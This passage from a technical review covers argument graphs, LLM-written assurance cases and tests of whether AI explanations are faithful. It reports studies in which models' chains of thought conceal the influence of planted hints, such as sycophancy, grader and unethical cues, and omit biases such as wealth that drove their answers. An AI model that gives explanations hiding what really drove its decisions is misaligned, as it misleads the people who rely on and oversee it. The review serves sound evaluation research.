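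The drop on new conversations fits an earlier result. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested four models on 17 collections of sentences. All four were versions of BERT, a type of language model from 2018 that researchers usually train to classify text. The models only had to decide whether a sentence was argumentative. The researchers trained each model on one collection and tested it on all 17. The best scores on a model's own collection averaged a macro F1 of 0.79. On other collections, 97% of the results were below that average and 62% were below 0.65.

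Feger and colleagues then removed the words that normally signal an argument, such as "because", "therefore" and "should", along with other grammatical words and punctuation. This deleted about half of each sentence, so that "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". Averaged over all the pairings of collections, BERT's score fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, and RoBERTa's stayed at 0.57. On the student essays, the best score fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Models that recognised arguments by their form should have done much worse, so these models had evidently learned mostly vocabulary. That helps them score well on an essay collection in which argumentative sentences tend to mention certain subjects.

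Two things complicate this conclusion. First, one of the four models, WRAP, had extra training meant to teach it the general features of arguments. It transferred somewhat better to new collections, and its performance fell more without the signalling words, as expected if it had learned something about form. Second, the 17 collections define an argument differently. Some require a claim, others a conclusion or evidence, and one relies on five phrases such as "so" and "I agree that". A model that learned one definition perfectly would fail a test based on another, as would a careful annotator given the wrong guidelines.

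The experiment also covered only sentence labels and fairly small trained models, so it does not establish that large prompted models rely on vocabulary in the same way. But it is a good reason not to use a model's score on essays to predict how well it will handle medical guidelines or refusal letters. In Bhargava and colleagues' results, prompted models also lose links on new material.

### Checking a graph without a reference

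Most people who generate a graph have no hand-built one to compare it with, and developers often ask another language model to review it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested such a reviewer on the 112 hand-built microtext graphs and on damaged copies of them. They converted the graphs into a fixed format and gave each copy one of four defects: a missing field, two items with the same identifier, a link to a nonexistent item, or circular support. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, reviewed every graph three times.

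The reviewer caught between 96% and 100% of the damaged graphs in at least one of the three attempts, depending on the type of defect. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and it changed its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs when given the same graph again. It had particular trouble with exceptions, which block an inference. It sometimes treated an exception as a premise supporting the conclusion and flagged the argument as self-defeating.

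An error rate of about one in ten is a serious problem if most graphs are sound. Suppose a generator damages 5 graphs in every 100. The reviewer would catch nearly all five but also reject about nine of the 95 good ones, so roughly two-thirds of its rejections would be mistaken. A developer who had every rejected graph revised would spend most of the effort on good graphs and might make some of them worse.

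An ordinary program can decide all four of these properties exactly, in about a millisecond, while the model took almost three seconds. It can also find statements with no links and check that each statement's wording appears in the source. Its perfect score in the experiment was expected, because the researchers chose defects that such a program is designed to detect. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak expect language models to find circles less reliably in larger ones.

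Exact checks work only on what the format defines. Bąba and Chudziak also had the model add details to the graphs, including the name of the reasoning pattern behind each argument. The format didn't list permitted names for these patterns, and the model invented some in 24 of the 112 graphs. Where the format did provide a list, as it did for types of statement, the model used only the listed options.

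A proposed second level of checking, not yet tested, would use a solver to apply rules like Dung's and see whether the main claim survives the attacks in the graph. If it did not, the program would flag the graph for closer review.

The grant graph with the misplaced arrow would pass both levels. Every field could be in order, there is no circle, and C still stands because A2 defeats A1. Deciding whether the letter offers the savings as a reason for refusal or as a sign of high income requires interpreting the letter. Bąba and Chudziak leave such questions to language models and, where the answer remains uncertain, to people.

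### Assurance cases written by language models

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Engineers often draw one as a graph in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its nodes include goals (the claims), strategies (the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones) and solutions (the evidence). *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to let a language model write the first draft.

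Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared assurance cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with cases written by people. They took both from two earlier studies, by Sivakumar and colleagues and by Odu and colleagues. A program paired human statements with machine-written ones to maximize total similarity. *Node recall* is the share of human statements that were paired. *Edge F1* measures how closely the links among the paired statements match.

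| Source of the cases | Human cases | Average statements, human / machine | Text similarity | Node recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 2 | 11.5 / 16.2 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Odu and colleagues | 5 | 24.2 / 17.1 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan infer that GPT-4o captures the content of an assurance case more reliably than its structure. This would agree with the results on essays and conversations, but these figures only weakly support it.

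The published method sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so a statement about brakes can be matched with one about passwords if nothing better is available. Node recall therefore depends mainly on how many statements each graph has, and a long enough case about a completely different machine might have scored just as well. In the first row, the machine-written cases are longer on average than the human ones, so nearly every human statement is matched and recall should be close to 1. In the second row, the machine-written cases average 17.1 statements and the human ones 24.2, which would give a recall of about 0.71. The reported values, 0.99 and 0.75, are close to these estimates.

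Text similarity is very low in both rows (identical texts would score 1), and recall is higher in the row with the less similar texts. This adds to the doubt, because a measure of shared content should be higher when the texts are more similar.

Poor pairing would also lower the edge scores, because if the program pairs unrelated statements, their links will seldom coincide, however well GPT-4o organised its case. The earlier studies had published only the statements in the machine-written cases, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add the links afterwards. A low edge F1 could therefore come from the original case, the later prompt or the pairing, and seven human cases are too few to separate these explanations. An expert could resolve much of the uncertainty by reading a sample of the pairs and marking those with the same meaning.

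Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained graph neural networks, which learn from both the text in a graph's nodes and the links between them, to tell human cases from machine-written ones. The summary of their paper gives an F1 of about 0.94, while the detailed results for the four main networks range from 0.964 to 0.984. High scores are easy to get on this test set because it had 61 machine-written cases and only 11 human ones. A program that always answered "machine" would score about 0.92. The best networks did better, with about two mistakes in 72 cases.

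It is less clear what the networks had learned to recognise. Of the 46 human cases in the collection, 39 are safety trees for drones, each covering a single requirement. The machine-written cases are all in GSN, and each covers a whole product. A network could therefore separate most of the human cases from the machine-written ones by subject or format, without learning anything about how people and language models argue. The researchers found that the links affected the networks' answers much less than the statements did. They also acknowledge that the networks may have picked up traces of the prompt that added the links.

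The same mismatch affects a more practical test, in which networks predicted whether two statements in a human case were linked. One network scored an F1 of 0.82 after training on human cases and 0.53 after training on machine-written ones. The machine-written cases were clearly a poor substitute as training data, but they differed from the test cases in format as well as author, so the drop can't be attributed to GPT-4o's reasoning alone.

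Language models don't yet seem able to take over reviewing these cases either. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into explicit rules and gave them to four models. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real faults but also invented others, and some of their comments were too general to help anyone fix the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that a human reviewer still has to refine the models' reviews.

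## How can one test whether a stated reason influenced a decision?

To find out whether a stated reason influenced a decision, a researcher has to rerun the system that made the decision on altered inputs. Scoring a graph against a reference graph, or asking a reviewer to check it, never involves that system. An argument graph helps plan these runs because each arrow implies a prediction. If P1 supports C in the grant graph, an income below the limit should make refusal less likely. If A2 attacks A1 and A1 attacks P1, registering a dependant should weaken the case for refusal.

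The arrows in the graph also determine which premises a test should change together. P1 (income above the limit) and P2 (undeclared savings) are separate grounds for refusal, so an office that honestly applied both rules would still refuse an applicant who corrected only one. A researcher who changed one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Linked premises can be tested one at a time, because removing either should undo the conclusion.

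Researchers use four main tests of this kind, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Deleting or keeping the cited evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They score a model's cited passages for agreement with the human ones and, separately, for faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they run the model again without the cited passages, and then with nothing else. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input x, and r is the cited evidence, the two scores are:

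comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the evidence was removed. Sufficiency should be *low*, which means that confidence stayed nearly the same when the model was given only the evidence. If the grant system gives refusal a probability of 0.9, and still does after the income and savings are deleted from the application, the letter's reasons have a comprehensiveness of 0. The refusal must depend on something else, in this case the postcode, which the score does not identify.

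The two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose a different grant system looks at three facts: a high income, undeclared savings and a late form. With all three, it gives refusal a probability of 0.9. A high income gives 0.6, whether or not the form is late. Undeclared savings give only 0.3 alone but 0.8 together with a late form. One letter cites the income and another cites the savings:

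| Cited reason | Refusal with only this reason | Refusal without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Undeclared savings | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The income letter scores higher on sufficiency and the savings letter on comprehensiveness, and neither score is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle which comparisons should count, so anyone who picks a score must justify it by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they deny credit, which has to list the "principal reasons". One bank has proposed choosing those reasons by their average contribution to the model's score, and Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some choices in that procedure but leaves others unsettled.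 For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, comprehensiveness seems more relevant, provided that deleting a fact has about the same effect as correcting it.

That condition often isn't met. A system might refuse a form with no income figure because it is incomplete, which would make income look irrelevant. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) raises a similar worry that cutting words from a text can make a model behave strangely, and replaces them with neutral placeholders instead. Scores also depend on how much text is deleted. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that researchers usually delete a different number of words in each dataset, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable. At the extreme, an explanation that cites the entire input gets a perfect sufficiency score even though it is useless.

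### Planting a hint

A researcher who doesn't know what influences a model can add a known influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. In the grant case, the researcher could take an application that the system approves and add a note saying that a colleague would refuse it. If the system then refuses the application, a faithful letter should mention the note.

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They designed tasks to draw out unfaithful explanations and found that models' chains of thought concealed several kinds of bias, including a tendency to agree with the user's suggestion. In their questions about social stereotypes, they added weak evidence about each person, which the model could cite to justify a biased choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025)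 extended the work to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These models also rarely disclosed a hint that had clearly influenced their answer, as Tapwal, Kumar and Maple recount in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026).

The usual procedure is to ask each question with and without the hint and keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the explanation acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such rates for newer reasoning models. It graded the same kinds of hint in two ways, once with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge and once with a separate grading pipeline:

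| Type of hint | Cases | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to the Sonnet judge, models were least likely to acknowledge the first two types of hint, which rely on social pressure, and most likely to acknowledge the last two, which involve breaking rules. One model, Step-3.5-Flash, acknowledged consistency hints only 13.9% of the time. But the two graders disagree sharply about sycophancy, which has the second-lowest acknowledgment rate under one and the highest under the other. An explanation can repeat a user's opinion without stating that it influenced the answer, and graders have to decide whether that counts as acknowledgment. Until they agree, a single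 acknowledgment rate is weak evidence of how candid a model is.

A failed hint test doesn't always mean that the explanation is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it, and the chain of thought could then record that argument accurately but omit the hint. The explanation would be incomplete, which matters more if the hint was a bribe than if it was a formatting quirk. Some models also change their answers from one run to the next, so a few switches to the hinted answer will happen by chance.

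Passing the test is evidence only about the influence the researcher planted. The test is also becoming harder to run on strong models, because hints sway them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". A model that ignores every hint produces no cases to score, even if its explanations of ordinary decisions are poor.

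Tapwal and colleagues applied the idea to language models that judge other models' work. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of the same content by the same model, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers first swapped the labels, then revealed the true ones. In ordinary judging, the models changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. The summaries had not changed, so their accuracy and fluency could not explain the new verdicts, whatever the models' explanations said. When the judges had to write notes with quoted passages and could not revise them before scoring, the rate fell to 5–22%. This procedure reduces the label's influence, which may be more useful than getting the judge to report it. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

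### Changing one concept

The third test is the counterfactual test from the nursing example, which changes a fact already in the input. In the grant case, changing the savings does not change the refusal, but changing the postcode reverses it. Either income or savings alone might have been enough for a refusal, so the researcher also has to correct both together. The system still refuses, so the two supporting arrows in the annotator's graph are wrong as claims about what influenced the decision.

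Matton and colleagues automated this test for questions written in ordinary language. GPT-4o lists each question's concepts, such as the candidates' ages, along with their current values and plausible alternatives. It then rewrites the question, changing only one concept. Some edits swap information between two people, and others remove it. The model under test answers every version 50 times because its answers vary.

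The causal effect of a concept is the average difference between the answers before and after the change:

CE = average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before the change)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. If a new postcode cuts the grant system's refusal rate from 90% to 10%, the effect is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. Declaring the savings leaves the rate at 90%, so its effect is 0.

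Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of any one edit's effect, so Matton and colleagues fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to all the questions together. The model assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size, so evidence about gender in one question makes the estimate for gender in another more precise, even if gender helps a candidate in one and hurts them in the other. They also use GPT-4o to measure how often the explanations cite each concept. A second hierarchical model estimates the correlation between these frequencies and the concepts' effects, which serves as the faithfulness score.

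They tested three models on 30 questions from Turpin and colleagues' social-bias task and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily change with more questions. The individual cases are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven, and the models are asked who is generally incompetent. All three nearly always said that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the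 men's actions were ambiguous. But when the question didn't mention the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help. So the mention of wealth was part of the reason they had declined to choose, probably because of safety training, and their explanations left it out.

Swapping the men's wealth revealed a more worrying omission. GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one, a bias that runs against the usual stereotype, but its explanations almost never cited wealth as a reason. It still scored 0.72 on this question because the men's tasks had the largest effect on its answers (0.37) and it always cited them. Wealth had an effect of 0.28 and a mention rate of 2%. The score is a correlation, so it can stay high when an explanation cites one influence and omits another that is nearly as strong. GPT-4o scored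 −0.34 on the same question because it always cited the tasks, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

For the medical questions, the researchers only removed concepts, because it is hard to know how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect the answer. In one question, a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, and the model has to choose her long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor checking the explanation would look at the wrong evidence.

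Concept edits are more realistic than deletions, but they can still mislead. GPT-4o makes some mistakes in its edits, and Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. When Mayne and colleagues applied it to breast cancer records, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details. They also object that changing one concept at a time misses interactions, which is also the problem with the two grounds in the grant letter. The score also ignores whether a concept counted for or against a decision. An explanation that presents a candidate's age as an advantage gets full credit for mentioning age even if the model had counted it against her.

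### Predicting other decisions

An explanation that gives the real reasons for a decision should help a reader predict what the system will do next, a property called *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the observer predicts an output from the input and the explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where the observer sees one decision with its explanation and predicts the decision on a changed input. Forward simulation is easier to pass by accident, because the explanation can reveal the output.

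Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual simulation on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records about matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover into yes-or-no questions. For each question, they picked another record that differed in at most two features. Five other models then predicted the tested model's answer on that second record, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. The *normalised simulatability gain* is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

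NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The NSG is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the explanations close, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% gives an NSG of about 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of records, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, giving an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%.

This is the best evidence so far that models' explanations of themselves contain information about how they decide, but some of the gain probably has little to do with self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and the replacements did almost as well. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In the other four families, the models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 3.0 points.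 An outside model can't report what went on inside the original model, so around nine-tenths of the gain must come from something like general knowledge of which facts usually matter for heart disease or income. The small remainder was consistent across all five families, and the researchers reasonably take it as a sign of some privileged access.

Despite the average gain, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to let it carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, the model chose to swerve. The gain was only 6.0% on such moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes records.

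An explanation can predict behaviour well but omit the real influence if the stated reason tends to accompany the real one. Suppose 100 other people apply for the grant. Fifty live in the postcodes that the system refuses, and 40 of those have incomes above the limit, compared with 10 of the other 50. An observer who believes the letter predicts refusal for everyone with an income above the limit and approval for everyone else. Those predictions are right in 80 of the 100 cases, although income played no part in the decisions. If the observer would have got 60 right without the letter, the NSG is 50%, higher than any model achieved in Mayne and colleagues' study. The study's closely matched pairs would catch part of this, because in some pairs the income would change and the postcode would not. But if the records didn't include postcodes, the test could not reveal their influence.

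An explanation may also be accurate but incomplete. GPT-3.5's explanation of its bake sale answer named the men's tasks, which did affect the answer, so it would help a predictor in many variants of the question but fail in those where the answer depended on wealth. High simulatability is therefore compatible with the omissions that Matton and colleagues found.

The positive result may not hold for other kinds of task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses both people and models as predictors, also found benefits, according to Mayne and colleagues. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictor models, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. The study suggests that the difference in tasks may explain the contrast.

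### Training models to give faithful explanations

If a test can score an explanation, developers can also train a model on the score. However, they have no set of correct explanations for the model to imitate, because a correct explanation depends on what influenced that particular model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore trains on constructed explanations that are likely, but not certain, to be more faithful than the model's own.

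Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and is rewarded for good ones. They inserted a random word or a biased remark, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, into a question. They rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. The score is the correlation across a dataset between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0.

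They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The first two columns of scores come from new questions in the training datasets, and the last two from datasets that the models had not trained on:

| Model and type of insertion | Familiar datasets, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
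| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, biased remarks | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, biased remarks | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains are large on familiar datasets but transfer unevenly to new ones, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent. Only Qwen with biased remarks kept its full gain. Llama kept a modest part of its gain with biased remarks, and with random words both models ended up close to 0.

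Transfer from one type of insertion to the other was weaker still. Only Llama improved noticeably on familiar datasets, reaching 0.178 in one direction. According to the paper's text, it reached this score when trained on random words and tested on biased remarks, but the results table shows the reverse. Scores barely moved in the other three combinations. The models seem to have learned mostly to report the kind of influence they trained on.

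Even some of the successes are doubtful. In one example, the question asks what Remy, who is hurrying to give directions, will want to do next. The researchers had inserted the word "tutorially" into one of the options, which changed Llama's answer. After training, Llama explained that Remy would not worry about giving directions in "a tutorially fashion", and it earned the reward because the word appeared. A reader would not learn from this explanation that the word had changed the answer. The researchers also labelled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions shifting to fit the old labels.

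*Would this change your answer?* examined whether training carries over to a different test. The trained models gave confident, specific accounts of what would change their answers, but these were often wrong. The new explanations helped weak predictor models anticipate what the trained models would do, but made strong predictors worse at it.

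## Does a graph of a model's written reasoning show what the model relied on?

Researchers can test a chain of thought more closely than a refusal letter because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes each new one, so they can remove a step and see what the model writes instead. The results are mixed. The premises a graph lists for a step are usually enough to predict most of what the model wrote there. But people reading the same kind of text are bad at identifying which earlier sentence would change the next one if removed, and different measures of what the model relied on often give conflicting results.

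### Turning written steps into a graph

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, one model writes out its reasoning and a second, DeepSeek V4 Pro, turns it into a "semantic reasoning graph". For each step, the second model lists a smallest sufficient set of earlier steps, called the step's *parents*. The graph's edges connect each step to its parents. If the reasoning has no numbered steps, the second model first divides it into steps.

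In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead analyze pairs of steps. A simple program splits the text at words such as "Therefore" and "However". A small Llama model then labels how each step relates to each later one, for example as an inference or a repetition, and scores the relation's strength from 0 to 10. Merging repeated steps can create loops, which show where the reasoning returns to an earlier point.

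An edge in either graph shows what would justify a step, not what caused the model to write it. The graph also leaves out any work the model didn't write down. In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues imagine a version of their Catalan program that computes two numbers at a time and writes down only the second. A graph of its output would have no nodes for the unwritten numbers, although the program needed them.

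The second model's instructions also affect the graph. In the grant case, a high income alone justifies refusal, and so do undeclared savings. Each is a smallest sufficient set, so a second model told to find one has to choose between them, and the graph omits the other ground even if the grant system used both. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to list the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on and to make sure that a path led to the final answer. A model that guessed its answer and ignored its own reasoning would therefore still get a connected graph.

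Some graphs combine several pieces of reasoning. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample five solutions to a problem, merge their graphs, drop the weakly supported edges, and write a new solution from the result. This may improve the answer, but the merged graph can't be faithful to any of the five original solutions.

A graph can be useful without showing what the model relied on. Banfi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether the final answer was correct from the graph's structure, without its text. On difficult science questions, the network was right 65–71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the reasoning, compared with 58–66% for a simple baseline. When it correctly predicted success, it gave most weight to early planning steps. Banfi and colleagues note that this weighting explains the network's predictions, not the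 language model's behavior.

### How much do the parents explain?

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* goes further and measures how much the first model relied on each step's parents. The researchers compute the model's predictions for every word of a step under three conditions. The model always sees the original problem, along with either all the earlier steps, only the parents, or no earlier steps. This gives two quantities:

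D1 = divergence between predictions from all earlier steps and predictions from the parents alone

D2 = divergence between predictions from the parents alone and predictions from no earlier steps

The divergence is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Matton and colleagues used to measure a concept's effect, here added up over the words of the step. D2 is the information that the parents supply, and D1 is what the other earlier steps add. Averaged over all the solutions that the model might write, the two add up to the total information that the earlier steps provide. The score is the part that the parents leave unexplained:

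unfaithful share = D1 / (D1 + D2)

Suppose the grant system writes one step noting the postcode and another finding that the income exceeds the limit, then refuses the grant. The second model lists only the income step as a parent of the refusal. If the two steps together supply 2.0 units of information about the refusal, and the income step alone 1.5, then D2 is 1.5, D1 is 0.5 and the unfaithful share is 0.25. The score shows that something besides the income step contributed to the refusal.

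It can do so only because the system wrote the postcode down. The application is in the model's input in all three conditions, so if the system took the postcode directly from the application, D1 could be close to 0. Detecting such omitted influences still requires the hint and counterfactual tests.

D1 is also closer to DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score than to a test of what the model used. Suppose a solution works out the same angle in steps 2 and 5, and step 6 needs it. If the first model copied the angle from step 5 but the second model lists step 2 as the parent, the edge is wrong. D1 will still be near 0, a nearly perfect score, because step 2 contains the same angle.

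Even with a perfect graph, the scores would be approximate. The researchers compute them by leaving steps out of a solution, and a solution with gaps is unusual input for a model, so some of the divergence may come from the gaps themselves.

For Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, the average unfaithful share of a whole solution was about 18% on MATH, 20% on the harder Omni-MATH-2, and 26% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. For the final answer alone, it was 3% to 5%. The parents therefore supplied most of the information the model took from its earlier steps. This is the best evidence that a graph of the text can come close to showing what the model relied on, though the problem of repeated results still applies.

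The graph also shows which steps have no path to the answer. When the researchers removed all of these steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten tests. This is what we would expect if the answer doesn't need those steps, but it is fairly weak support for the graph, because earlier studies found that removing many reasoning steps often has little effect on a model's answers.

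### Testing the measure with private information

To check whether the score detects hidden influences, the researchers put private information in the prompt and told the model not to mention it. In one condition, an expert endorsed the answer that the model had given originally. In another, the prompt contained an outline of the subgoals from the model's original solution. The table gives Qwen3-30B's average unfaithful share, in percent:

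| Dataset | Part scored | No private information | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole solution | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole solution | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole solution | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

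The researchers expected the endorsed answer to affect mainly the final answer and the outline to affect the whole solution, and the scores follow that pattern. The outline's effect is large only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In a third condition, the expert called the original answer wrong, and the researchers kept the cases where the model changed it. For Ministral-3-8B, a smaller model, the unfaithful share of the final answer on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 15% to 33%. Qwen3-30B's increases in this condition were much smaller and less certain.

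The reason the scores rise is less clear. The private information is in the prompt, but D1 measures reliance on earlier steps. A model that already has an endorsed answer can rely less on its own steps, so D2 may have shrunk, which would raise the share even if D1 stayed the same.

The result also depends on which model draws the graph. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash drew graphs very similar to DeepSeek's, with an edge F1 of 0.92 to 0.95 for each pair of extractors. But the outline's effect on the whole-solution share on MATH almost disappeared with GPT-6.1 Terra's graphs, rising only from 19.7% to 19.8%. The effect of the endorsed answer on the final answer remained. The extractors were all language models, so their agreement is evidence that they read solutions in similar ways, but not that a mathematician would draw the same edges.

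The unfaithful share also depends on the solution's format. When Qwen3-30B solved MATH problems without a prescribed step format, the unfaithful share of the final answer was 9.2%, about three times as high as with one. Scores from solutions in different formats are therefore not comparable.

Models tend to be more uncertain about a final answer when its unfaithful share is high. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. The rank correlation between unfaithful share and entropy ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Part of this correlation may come from the measure itself, because a model that is almost certain in every condition makes nearly the same predictions in each, which keeps D1 small. The correlation weakened or reversed for steps further from the answer. Neither the score for the answer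 nor the score for the whole solution was consistently related to correctness, so a low unfaithful share is no reason to trust an answer.

The score has also proved hard to improve. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen3 model to make each step more predictable from its parents. Its unfaithful share on MATH was then 19.66%, against 19.77% after ordinary training on correct solutions, which is well within the margin of error. Before either kind of training, the share was lower, at 17.26%.

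### Can readers find the links?

A person who graphs a chain of thought by hand has the same difficulty as a language model that graphs one, because both have only the text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people identify the links that affect what a model writes.

The researchers took 30 reasoning texts by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 simple arithmetic problems. To find the real links between sentences, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off random sampling, so any change in the target sentence could only result from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored scores in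 between.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if removed. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that would replace the target.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a significant difference. Voting helped somewhat, as the most popular option was right on 40% of the questions. It was also right on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, so strong agreement did not indicate that they had found the real link.

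One question shows why the task is hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model starts to discuss what it should find first. A careful annotator would probably choose another option as the premise, one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting that option changes nothing, presumably because the model can still read the distance in the problem itself.

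The test can detect links that affect the order of the writing but may not affect the answer. In this example, the deletion changed which sentence came next, but the model might have stated the length of the sprint one sentence later and then solved the problem in the same way. A reader who missed such a link could still correctly understand how the model reached its result. The test also misses information that two earlier sentences both supply, because it deletes only one sentence at a time.

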